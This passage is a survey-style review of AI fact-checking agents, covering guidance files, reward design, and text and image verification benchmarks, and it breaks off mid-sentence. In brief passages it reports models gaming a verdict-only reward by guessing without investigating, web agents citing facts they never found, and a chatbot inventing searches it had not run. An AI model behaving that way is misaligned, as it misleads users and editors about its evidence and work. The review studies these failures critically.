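Neither system contains much of what a fact-checker knows about where to look. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tried to add this knowledge with SkillCheck, a version of DEFAME that can consult AFP's methods. They had Claude Opus 4.7 condense two AFP documents into a short instruction file and ten reference files. The files cover tasks such as breaking up a claim, wording a search, ranking sources, checking whether two sources are independent, tracing a quotation and deciding when the evidence is enough. At each step, the model picks the relevant files from a list, and the program adds their text to the prompt.

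The researchers compared SkillCheck with plain DEFAME on 491 AVeriTeC claims, using the documents supplied with the benchmark and averaging the results over at least three runs.

| Model | Accuracy, DEFAME | Accuracy, SkillCheck | Macro F1, DEFAME | Macro F1, SkillCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 43.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 41.7% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | 46.2% | 47.7% |
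| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 46.7% |

The gains in accuracy are statistically significant for every model except Qwen, but the gain in macro F1 is significant only for GPT-4o. A four-point gain in accuracy on 491 claims is about 20 more correct verdicts. Qwen and GPT-4o date from 2024, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 2026.

DEFAME's baseline score can also vary between tests by more than the effect in question. Braun and colleagues reported 74.0% for DEFAME with GPT-4o, almost as high as SkillCheck's 74.8%, but only 59.2% with GPT-4o mini, ten points lower than in the new runs. Chen and colleagues used the published code, so something else must have changed, perhaps the models or the settings. Their comparison is still fair because both systems ran on the same claims, and *ClaimCheck* also lists DEFAME at 70.5%.

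They removed parts of the system to see where the gain came from. The table shows the gain in accuracy over plain DEFAME, in percentage points.

| What the model could consult | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| AFP's original documents | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Condensed files, while searching only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Condensed files, while searching and judging | 4.0 | 4.8 |

Most of the gain came from the search stage. The original documents contain the same advice but gave almost no gain, so it isn't enough to put a newsroom's handbook in the prompt. The condensed files turn general principles into concrete steps, such as a search pattern for finding an official transcript on government sites. Chen and colleagues did not test the files in the judging stage alone, so these results don't show how much the files would help a system that already had good evidence.

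Part of the gain might come from searching more. The researchers list more queries for SkillCheck than for DEFAME in all three worked examples, and they did not compare the systems with equal numbers of searches. But more searching did not help the small model in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, which makes this explanation less likely. SkillCheck also costs more. With GPT-4o, the price per claim rose from about 1.1 cents to 7 cents because the files make the prompts about nine times longer. GPT-4o mini with the files cost 0.4 cents per claim and was more accurate than GPT-4o without them.

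The researchers ran an open-web test on 199 dated claims from November 2023 onwards, some with pictures, and excluded pages published after each claim. Professional guidance raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.1% with GPT-4o, from 39.7% to 46.7% with GPT-4o mini and from 56.4% to 62.9% with Qwen3.5-35B. These gains are at least as large as those on AVeriTeC, but GPT-4o's macro F1 rose by only 1.8 points, and even with guidance the best system got more than a third of the claims wrong.

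One worked example of what the advice changes is the claim that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. DEFAME found an order encouraging vaccination and a mandate for soldiers, and called the evidence conflicting. SkillCheck searched for Trump's statements and for federal policy, found a document stating that public health is mainly the responsibility of states and local governments, and correctly answered "refuted".

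In another example, the advice led to a mistake on the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas. DEFAME found an estimate of 53.5% for 2022, judged this close enough and correctly answered "supported". SkillCheck looked for an official figure for 2020, found only a speech in which Nigeria's president gave the number, and answered "not enough evidence". A fact-checker might well have rejected the speech too, but would then have looked up the official statistics or called the statistics office.

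The third example is a remark that Amy Coney Barrett supposedly made at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing, about having seven children and being used to stupid questions. DEFAME accepted the quotation because she had held up a blank notepad at the hearing. SkillCheck found no source for it and correctly answered "refuted". But in the Nigerian case, SkillCheck had also failed to find a direct source and answered "not enough evidence". Failing to find a quotation refutes it only if one has read the full transcript, and the record of the check does not show that the agent did.

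These results suggest that models lack some professional method by default but can apply it when they receive it in a usable form. This gap accounts for only a modest part of their errors. With GPT-4o, DEFAME got 29.2% of the claims wrong and SkillCheck 25.2%, so the advice removed about one error in seven. Advice on where to look is also less useful when the agent can't access the source.

### Training on the steps as well as the verdict

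Researchers can train a model to investigate instead of telling it how. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If only the right verdict is rewarded, the model can get the reward without investigating. On AVeriTeC, a model that asks useless questions and then guesses "refuted" is right about 61% of the time.

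Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, therefore reward three things. The model writes questions about the claim, searches for the answers and gives a verdict, and the total reward for an attempt is

R = match(questions) + match(questions with answers) + 1(verdict correct).

Each match runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the wording of the model's questions or answers resembles the annotators'. The last term is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each claim, and training favours those that score above the average of the eight. If two attempts both reach the right verdict, but one has matches of 0.45 and 0.30 and the other 0.15 and 0.10, a reward for the verdict alone gives both a score of 1. Adding the matches raises their scores to 1.75 and 1.25, so training favours the better investigation.

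The researchers trained four small Qwen models and tested them on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims.

| Model | Accuracy, verdict reward only | Accuracy, all rewards | AVeriTeC score, verdict reward only | AVeriTeC score, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.6% | 68.8% | 34.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 70.2% | 31.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 69.6% | 39.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 70.3% | 35.4% | 46.4% |

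The models trained on the verdict alone did only slightly better than always answering "refuted", as one would expect if guessing earns rewards. Rewarding the steps raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points.

The larger jump in the AVeriTeC score is less impressive than it looks. The models were trained with rewards based on METEOR, a measure of shared wording that the score also uses. The average match for questions and answers rose only from 0.26–0.28 to 0.30–0.31. The score requires a match of 0.25, so a small rise near that threshold can bring many claims over it. METEOR is also a poor guide to the quality of evidence, as the 2024 contest showed, and it gives little credit for good evidence that the annotators did not use.

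The gain in accuracy does not have this problem, but it is not a large improvement over other methods. HerO, a system from the 2024 contest, got 69.2% with Qwen3-8B, one point less than the trained model. Training clearly saved time. The trained models took 7 to 22 seconds per claim, while InFact, the 2024 winner, took 16 to 288 seconds with the same models.

*EAVer* (2026) also trains a single model to carry out the whole check. This training improved macro F1 for all six Qwen and Llama models on a benchmark from outside the training domain, with a gain of 17.4 points for the weakest, Qwen2.5-7B. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence on whether the strongest models need such training.

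### Right decisions without right reasoning

An agent can reach the right verdict without investigating, so verdict accuracy alone doesn't measure how well it investigates. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. Its tasks are web administration and moderation, not fact-checking. An agent reviews a suspicious Wikipedia edit, decides on a refund in an online shop's back office or judges whether a Reddit user has broken the rules. The information it sees first often suggests the wrong decision, and the facts it needs to decide correctly are on other pages, such as an order history or a user's earlier posts.

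The agent gets three scores. Investigation is the share of the necessary pages that the agent visited. Reasoning is a grade that another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gives the agent's written explanation after comparing it with the true facts. Decision is 1 for the best action, 0.8 for one that has much the same effect and 0 for any other. The experiments used eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a sample of 115 tasks. The table shows averages over the eight models, and its last column gives the change in the decision score when the prompt contained hints about where to look.

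| Task | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision | Change with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 30% | 37% | 54% | 0 |
| Shop refunds and fraud | 38% | 31% | 41% | +11.4 |
| Reddit moderation | 49% | 26% | 65% | +7.9 |

Models scored higher on decisions than on reasoning in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task type. On the Reddit tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% for its decisions and 28.0% for its reasoning. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because an agent that picks from a short list of actions will sometimes be right by luck but is very unlikely to write a correct explanation by luck. Decision scores alone can therefore overstate how well a model investigates.

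The Wikipedia agents hardly investigated. Their 30% comes mostly from the starting page, which loads automatically and counts as one of the required pages. Hints made them visit a few more pages but did not improve their decisions on average, and five of the eight models did worse. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to abandon a plausible first impression even after reading evidence against it. This is only a possible explanation, because they did not vary the strength of the contradiction. The hints also contained keywords from the correct answer, which is more help than real users could expect.

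In 12.6% of 2,424 recorded runs, the agent also cited facts in its explanation that it had not found on any page. For a fact-checker, this would be worse than a wrong verdict, because readers could not retrace the reasoning.

*Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared models' reasoning about scientific claims with that of human fact-checkers. GPT-5's reasoning matched the human reasoning in only 19.0% of 158 instances. In another 62.7%, its reasoning differed but was still relevant, sufficient and based on evidence. If both kinds count as acceptable, Claude Opus 4.7 did better, with acceptable reasoning in 86.9% of 84 instances, but it predicted the verdicts poorly.

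### Frontier models with a search tool

Most of these agents ran on small or old models. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, tested some of the strongest models of early 2026 on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of that year, later than any of the models' training data. The claims are in many languages and most come with images or videos. Each has a score from −1 (clearly false or misleading) to 1 (clearly sound), with 0 for complete uncertainty, and the model has to predict it. The main measure is the mean squared error,

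MSE = (1/N) × Σᵢ (predictionᵢ − true scoreᵢ)².

A model that calls a completely true claim completely false adds 4 to the sum, while one that answers 0 adds 1. Always answering 0 therefore gives an error of about 1. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking. The table also gives accuracy with search, after sorting the answers into sound, uncertain and unsound.

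| Model | Error, no search | Error, search tool | Error, inside DEFAME | Accuracy, search tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.826 | 0.841 | – | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | – | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | – | 82.9% |
| Gemma 4 (31B, open-weight) | 0.675 | 0.360 | 0.465 | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 0.450 | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 0.282 | 89.6% |

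A search tool did not improve GPT-4o's results, but the same tool cut Claude Opus 4.6's error by more than half. Newer models evidently make much better use of search. No model reached the 0.1 threshold, but Claude's error is equivalent to getting one answer in 22 completely backwards and the rest exactly right.

Models did worse inside DEFAME than on their own in all three comparisons. Three people who worked on DEFAME also worked on this benchmark, so they had no obvious reason to want that result. DEFAME's loop helped GPT-4o in 2024, but stronger models can probably plan their own searches better than its fixed stages allow. For example, it limits each search to three pages, while a stronger model could read and compare thirty.

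The accuracy figures probably overstate how well models investigate. Gemini 3 Flash got 81.4% right without search, on claims it could not have seen in training, so a claim's plausibility is often a good clue to whether it is true. Fact-checkers rarely publish checks of true claims, so the researchers had language models rewrite false claims into correct ones to make half of the set true. They looked for signs that models could recognise the rewritten claims and found no strong evidence that they could. Four language models scored the claims using the fact-checkers' articles, and the researchers left out claims on which the four disagreed strongly. People who scored 204 of the claims agreed with the resulting scores 97.5% of the time, but leaving out the disputed cases still makes the test easier than a newsroom's work.

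### Stronger models, better method or better sources

One could conclude from *VeriTaS* that general progress will solve the problem, and that guidelines and special training are temporary aids. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found similar evidence when it tested agents that look for false citations in legal documents. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average, while the small Qwen3-8B took 7.5. GPT-5 spent 38.9% of its actions going back to court opinions it had already found, much as a careful human checker would. It caught more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models caught around half. The task is easy in one respect, because the primary source is a court opinion that the agent can open.

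*ClaimCheck*, however, got 76.4% on AVeriTeC with Qwen3-4B, a very small model. It used a loop much like DEFAME's, with prompts written for that model, and searched the live web with a date limit. GPT-4o with OpenAI's web search got 74.6%, even though it could read the fact-checkers' articles. On 100 of the claims, Qwen3-4B got 75%, a model eight times larger got 76%, and OpenAI's o4-mini got 67%. The developers concluded that good design and good evidence matter more than size. But without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B got 54% on the same 100 claims, so the design relied heavily on that ability.

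These results conflict with *VeriTaS* less than they seem to. The AVeriTeC claims are old enough that all these models could have learned about them in training, the comparison on 100 claims is too small to separate 76% from 67% with much confidence, and o4-mini had to use prompts written for another model. More importantly, a newer small model can match a larger one. In *VeriTaS*, Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-5.2.

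The argument about sources is stronger. Usmanova and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 did well with reference evidence and badly with the results of a crude keyword search, and a better model would not have made those results more useful. A better agent can run better searches, which is why the frontier models gained so much from a real search tool. But it still cannot read unpublished pages or telephone local officials, as AFP's journalists did to find where a video was filmed. I expect stronger models to close most of the remaining gap on claims that can be settled from public documents, but access to sources will probably remain the limit for other claims.

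It is unclear whether strong models still need professional fact-checking methods, because no one seems to have tested a frontier model that has its own search tool both with and without the AFP files. The results so far show no clear trend with model strength. The files helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash less than they helped GPT-4o, but they helped Qwen3.5-35B, the weakest of the four models on AVeriTeC, least.

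Such a comparison would have to score the evidence as well as the verdict, which *VeriTaS* does not do. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain an editor checks before publishing: the claim, its citation, the passage cited, and the reliability of the source.

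## Claims with images

When a claim comes with a picture, the checker also has to find out whether someone altered or generated the picture, where and when it was taken, whether it has been published before, and whether the caption matches what it shows. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) cites a finding that about 80% of the online misinformation that fact-checkers have covered since 2020 combines text with images, video or audio. The two most common kinds of false image claim are real pictures with misleading captions and pictures that someone has manipulated or made up.

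### One photograph, from search to verdict

*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of social media posts that the fact-checking site Snopes has examined. In one example, a photograph supposedly showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China.

The natural first step is a reverse image search. The picture agency Getty Images holds the photograph, and according to its original caption, the people in it are convicted criminals at a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004. A checker who doubted the caption could compare any buildings or streets in the photograph with maps and satellite images of Wenzhou. The verdict is "false", although the photograph is genuine and was taken in China.

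Geng and colleagues illustrate this kind of location check with a picture of a bridge. The candidate places included the Sart Canal Bridge in Belgium and the Ringvaart aqueduct in the Netherlands. In the satellite view, the roads under the Sart bridge match those in the picture. The Ringvaart aqueduct crosses a four-lane motorway, which does not appear in the picture.

Xu and colleagues also ran their own agent, AgentFact, on the claim about the politicians, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. AgentFact runs a reverse image search and sorts the results into near-copies, other pictures of the same event and unrelated pictures. It then compares the post with the text around the pictures it keeps. It correctly answered "false", which an accuracy score would count as fully correct, but it did not identify Wenzhou as the place the picture came from. Its evidence was a page of Getty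 search results for stock photos of death row inmates and a general report on China's campaign against corruption.

Geng and colleagues collected 4,982 pictures from 22 fact-checking organisations, with claims in ten languages. To see where systems go wrong, they tested each step separately on the most recent part of the collection, with at most 1,478 examples per step. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, correctly identified the claim from a screenshot of a post in 38 of 50 posts that the researchers examined by hand. Of these 50, it misread sarcasm in three. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 then tried to recover the pictures' original context. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives credit for near misses, the best scores were 45 for the location, 45 for the people and 30 for the date.

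Of three ready-made detectors of fake images, the best had a macro F1 of 70% and another had only 6%. All three improved a lot after training on older pictures from the same collection, so a newsroom should probably test such a detector on its own cases before trusting it.

### The AVerImaTeC contest

AVerImaTeC is the counterpart of AVeriTeC for claims with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used this dataset. The dataset has 1,297 real claims from fact-checking articles. Each claim comes with one or more images, its date and place, a verdict, and evidence predating the claim that annotators found on the web. The test set has 352 claims, the latest from March 2025.

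The annotators used written evidence for 85% of the test claims, reverse image search for 67% and analysis of the picture itself for 21%. Only 1.6% of their answers are pictures. The search usually starts with a picture and ends with text about it, as it did with Getty's caption.

As in the text contests, a correct verdict counted only if the system's evidence covered enough of the reference evidence. The threshold was 0.3, compared with 0.5 in the 2025 text contest. If a piece of reference evidence included a picture, the system had to supply a similar one, and Gemma 3 27B judged the similarity. Teams could use a collection of pages and pictures that the organisers had built much as they did for the text contests, so finding evidence was again easier than on the open web.

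Fourteen teams submitted systems during development and six entered the final test.

| Team | Main model | Evidence score | AVerImaTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.5455 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.5369 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.3466 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.27 | 0.2557 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.28 | 0.2358 |
| fv | – | 0.16 | 0.1591 |
| Organisers' baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.17 | 0.1136 |

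HUMANE's score of 0.5455 corresponds to 192 of the 352 claims, three more than ADA-AGGR, so the contest hardly distinguishes the top two. The three best teams all used closed commercial models.

About 78% of the test claims are refuted, and systems again did poorly on the rare verdicts. HUMANE correctly labelled two of the seven claims with conflicting evidence and none of the 21 without enough evidence. The organisers' baseline came last overall but did best on the claims without enough evidence, labelling four correctly.

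Plain accuracy is almost uninformative on this benchmark. In *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC*, Jung, Yoon and Park (2026) report that the HUMANE team's system gave the right verdict on 90.8% of the 152 development claims when evidence is not considered in the scoring. But 92.8% of those claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have done better. With the evidence condition, the system scored 63.4%. The contest therefore relies almost entirely on this condition to distinguish a good system from a constant answer, and its results depend on how well the condition measures evidence.

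The automatic score matches human judgments of evidence only roughly. Cao and colleagues had members of the competing teams rate 25 samples of evidence from each of five teams. Two human raters agreed moderately on how much of the reference evidence a system had covered (a correlation of 0.50), while the automatic score agreed less well with the raters (0.31). For evidence from HUMANE, the winning system, the correlation between the automatic score and the raters was only 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, but the reference evidence sometimes includes the claim's own picture, which raters often thought unnecessary. HUMANE may therefore have lost points for leaving out unnecessary pictures. Across all the teams, though, the human ratings gave much the same ranking as the automatic score.

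Another doubt is whether Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on fact-checks memorized from its training data, which ends in January 2025. Only 22 of the test claims are newer. HUMANE scored 0.73 on those and 0.53 on the rest. Heavy reliance on memorized fact-checks should have lowered the score on newer claims, but 22 claims are too few to rule this out. Cao and colleagues suspect the newer claims scored higher because evidence on recent events is easier to find.

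### The winning system and a simpler one

HUMANE's system, VILLAIN, starts by repairing the supplied collection. Many pages in it had no text or only menus and login notices, so the team downloaded them again with an automated browser. This raised the average number of usable text documents per test claim from 1,429 to 1,789. The system then selects ten passages relevant to the claim's wording, ten from pages found by reverse image search, and a few images.

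Each claim takes eight calls to the model. The first three produce written reports, one on the passages about the claim, one on the pages that carried the picture, and one comparing the texts with the pictures. The model then writes 20 questions with answers, in four rounds of five. In each round it is given its earlier answers, so it can first ask where a photograph comes from and then what happened there. The final call picks the ten most useful question-answer pairs and gives the verdict.

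Jung and colleagues tested parts of this design on the development claims with smaller models. Leaving out the three reports lowered the score by 3.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.9 points with Qwen3-VL-32B. Using the unrepaired collection lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 points. These differences amount to two to seven of the 152 claims, and scores for the same system varied by about two points or more between repeated evaluations. The choice of model had a larger effect. The same design scored 63.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 27.2% with the smallest Qwen model.

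The third-placed team had won the 2025 text contest, and its system is as simple as before. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, make one call to GPT-5.1 per claim, at an average cost of 1.3 cents. The system searches for copies of each picture with Google Lens and keeps up to nine pages that predate the claim. GPT-5.1 receives the claim, its pictures, the text of those pages and seven passages from the supplied collection, and writes the questions, answers and verdict together.

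This system got 122 claims right, 70 fewer than HUMANE's system. The format of its evidence may explain some of the gap. On the development set, it scored 0.31 when it submitted only its answers as evidence and 0.39 when it put the question in front of each answer. The search was also a weakness. Google Lens often returned nothing for older claims or graphic pictures, and Facebook and Instagram block automated reading of their pages. Ullrich and Drchal did not run the system without reverse image search, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

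### When the picture helps

Vision-language models can look at the picture in a claim directly, which one would expect to help. Xu and colleagues tested whether it does on 1,268 posts from RW-Post. They gave three models the text of each post, with or without its picture and with or without the evidence from the Snopes article. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Text | Text and picture | Text and evidence | Text, picture and evidence |
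|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30.6 | 34.5 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7 | 26.9 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 30.9 | 30.3 | 44.0 | 40.8 |

The evidence raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 54 points, while the image changed it by at most four. The figures for the two open-weight models cover only answers in the required format, and about half of Qwen2-VL's answers were in that format. All three models were old by the time of the study.

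The picture helped little, even though the researchers had kept only posts in which it mattered. In a sample that people reviewed, 87% of the pictures were offered as direct proof of the claim. Such a picture usually looks like what the caption describes, so examining it more closely doesn't show that the caption is false. Without evidence, GPT-4o mini recognised only 7.5% of the false claims. The 84.5% result also overstates performance, because this evidence, like AVeriTeC's, comes from a finished fact-check.

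When the systems had to search the web themselves, AgentFact reached 57.8% accuracy on RW-Post and DEFAME reached 46.5%, both with GPT-4o mini. In tests of an earlier version of AgentFact, removing the text search cut accuracy from 57.0% to 37.3%, while removing the image search and analysis cut it only to 53.4%.

In *Beyond Retrieval*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on 226 claims with images that the news agency Reuters had checked after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was 90.3% with evidence written by people and 63.7% (82 errors) with evidence that DEFAME found. In 40 of the errors DEFAME had found too little evidence, in 38 it had found misleading or poor evidence, and the other four had other causes. When the evidence was misleading, the model judged a false claim true or a true one false, whereas a system that finds too little evidence can still abstain.

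Pictures can also serve as evidence for a text-only claim. *MOCHEG*, the set of PolitiFact and Snopes claims on which DEFAME was tested, includes the pictures from the fact-checkers' articles. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which every model received the article's text evidence. Some runs added the article's picture, and others added a picture that a search program picked from a large collection. The table shows accuracy in percent.

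| Model | Text evidence only | With the article's picture | With a retrieved picture | Best option for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.9 | 50.6 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 49.6 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 69.2 |

Adding a picture lowered the accuracy of all four models, though by less than a point for three of them when the picture came from the article itself. The last column counts a claim as correct if any of the three options led to the right verdict. The researchers treat this as the upper limit for a system that uses pictures only when they help. Part of the gain in that column is luck, because keeping the best of three answers raises the score even if the pictures are uninformative.

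The researchers then examined 112 validation claims for which the picture changed whether GPT-4o's verdict was right. The picture corrected 51 verdicts and made 61 wrong. Two people judged that the picture was necessary for only 32 of the claims. One of those 32 is about a scene from *The Simpsons* in which the mayor says he has cancelled a holiday, and the picture is a screenshot of that scene. The unnecessary pictures either repeated the text or were irrelevant, such as a portrait of someone the claim mentions.

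In one approach, a model writes an assessment of whether the picture is needed, and a second model uses this assessment to judge the claim. With evidence from a search, this raised accuracy on MOCHEG from 47.7% to 54.6%. Dropping the pictures that the first model considered unnecessary raised it only to 49.2%, so most of the gain must have come from the written assessment. Both models were small and had been trained on the same dataset.

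These results apply less well to a post whose picture is in dispute, because checking a photograph's caption requires the photograph. But they suggest that an agent should be selective about the extra pictures it collects.

### Reading every fact and still deciding wrongly

A system may also look at the right pictures, read them correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the card puzzle by Dai and colleagues (October 2026), Gemma-3-27B read every card but found a valid set of three in only about a fifth of the eight-card grids. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time, since only one of the 56 possible sets meets all the conditions.

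One possible explanation is that a model reads single cards well but loses track of them in a full grid. To test this, the researchers asked some of the models about individual cards while the whole grid was in view. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read everything correctly in 362 of 400 grids but chose the valid set for only 5.8% of those. The larger InternVL3-8B read everything correctly in 389 grids and chose the valid set for 13.4% of them.

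The models had more trouble working out which cards to pick than locating them. Four small Qwen and Gemma models found the three cards 66% to 98% of the time when the prompt described them, but 6% to 13% of the time when they had to work out the set themselves. They struggled to apply several conditions together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose a valid set 95% of the time when only colours and types mattered, 50% with only the budgets and 30% with only the compatibility rules, but 13% with all of them. Dropping conditions also makes more sets valid, so the first three figures exaggerate how well the model handles each condition.

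Two remedies worked. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 5.6% to 48.2% on 195 of the hardest puzzles when it reasoned through every card before answering. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 11.75% to 96.75% when it only copied the cards into a table and an ordinary program tried every combination. In all 3,137 cases where the copied table had exactly one solution, that solution was correct. But Gemma-3-4B kept leaving cards out of its table, and its score fell from 10.25% to 0.5%.

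The puzzle is synthetic, and few fact-checks come with rules that a program can apply. A program could check in the same way whether a date contradicts a caption or whether a set of figures adds up, but it could not decide whether a sentencing rally counts as "shortly before execution".

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (November 2026) tests whether ten open-weight models check the picture again after a false sentence, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap, is inserted into their written reasoning. It counts only items that the model answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one.

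On 1,000 questions about everyday photographs, ten models with 7 to 35 billion parameters kept 94% of their correct answers when the inserted sentence said only that they would examine the image carefully, and 50% when the sentence was false. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a written description that included the true fact, the models recovered from the false sentence in 86% of cases. On the items that each model could solve in both forms, the recovery rate was on average 35.5 points higher with text than with the picture. The models varied widely. With the picture, Gemma-4-26B recovered 84% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL 16%. Only Qwen3.6-35B did worse with text.

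The gap was about nine points on charts and on pages of mathematics. A false number in a chart often conflicts with the other numbers, while a blue wall is as plausible as a green one. The written description also had an advantage because it stated the disputed fact in words, so the model did not have to perceive anything.

Adding a sentence that told the model to check the statement against the image helped all ten models recover more often on the photographs, by 2 to 15 points, but some also began to doubt true statements. Training on examples of recovery worked better. It raised InternVL3.5-8B from 61% to 88% across the three kinds of item, and the improvement carried over to a wording not used in training.

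These are general questions about pictures with an artificial error, so they do not show how often this happens in fact-checking. But *Seeing Is Not Checking* describes a risk for any agent that writes down an early guess about where a photograph comes from and then builds on it.

### Pictures without a claim

Chatbots made this kind of mistake in a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes how the researchers gave ten photographs by professional photojournalists to seven chatbots: Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT. The chatbots had to say whether each picture was real and give its location, date and source. Only 14 of the 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer. A fact-checker could have found all three fairly quickly by following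 the links from a reverse image search.

Most of the chatbots did not run such a search. They described the picture in words and searched for the description, which can fit many pictures. A photograph of a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco was mistaken for one of shelling in Ukraine because both showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. For a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity identified a Spanish-looking number plate and the style of the buildings, then found the correct date and photographer. Grok identified much the same details but gave too much weight to the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt and placed the flood in Venice.

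Every chatbot tested called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because its search had not found the picture in reputable media, which is the same mistake as calling a quotation false because a search failed to find it. Copilot made up an investigation, including searches it had not run, and credited a picture from Myanmar to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

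The test was small, with only ten photographs, and strict in requiring the photographer's name. The chatbots were better at identifying locations, and CJR mentions a test by the investigative group Bellingcat in which some ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at this task. The Tow Center reran its test when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search, and it got just over a quarter of the photographs completely right, more than any other model.

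*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) was a larger test that gave newer models proper tools and asked them whether the situation in each of 1,527 uncaptioned pictures was factual. How a picture was made does not matter, so an AI-generated picture of a documented event counts as supported. The researchers made some of the false pictures, with one deliberate error in each, and took others from fact-checking sites.

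Each model first judged the pictures by looking at them, then worked as an agent with up to 24 actions, including web search, reverse image search, reading pages and inspecting details of the picture. The researchers blocked fact-checking sites. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on supported pictures and its accuracy on refuted ones, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. They also report how often a correct verdict came with sufficient grounds for the deciding fact.

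| Model | Balanced accuracy, looking only | Balanced accuracy, agent | Correct with sufficient grounds, looking only | Correct with sufficient grounds, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |
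| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | – | 79.1% | – | 52.3% |

GPT-5.5 judged about three-quarters of the pictures correctly from the image alone, but it almost never gave adequate grounds. Searching raised its balanced accuracy by only two points, but it raised the share of pictures with a well-supported correct verdict by 47 points. Even as an agent, it lacked sufficient grounds for about a third of its correct verdicts. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the grounds against private reference material. It was also one of the models tested and had helped train the small Qwen model, so small differences in the last column deserve little weight.

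Image search tools mattered more here than in RW-Post. Without image search, the trained Qwen model's balanced accuracy fell from 79.1% to 74.5%, and its share of correct verdicts with sufficient grounds fell from 52.3% to 40.0%. Removing web search lowered accuracy by a similar amount and lowered that share more, to 35.9%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least as prone to doubt true pictures as the chatbots in the Tow Center's test. From the pictures alone, it rejected 96.5% of those showing situations that the evidence refutes, but accepted only 28.7% of those showing situations that the evidence supports. Searching as an agent raised the second figure only to 29.7%.

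## Confidence, abstention and explanations

A newsroom could still use a system that often lacks sufficient grounds for its verdicts, as GPT-5.5 did in *EviScene*, if the output showed editors which verdicts to recheck. The model's stated confidence, a refusal to give a verdict or an unconvincing explanation might show this.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually ask a model to state its confidence beside each verdict and compare the stated figures with the results. The standard measure is expected calibration error. It sorts N verdicts into bins by stated confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and averages the gap in each bin:

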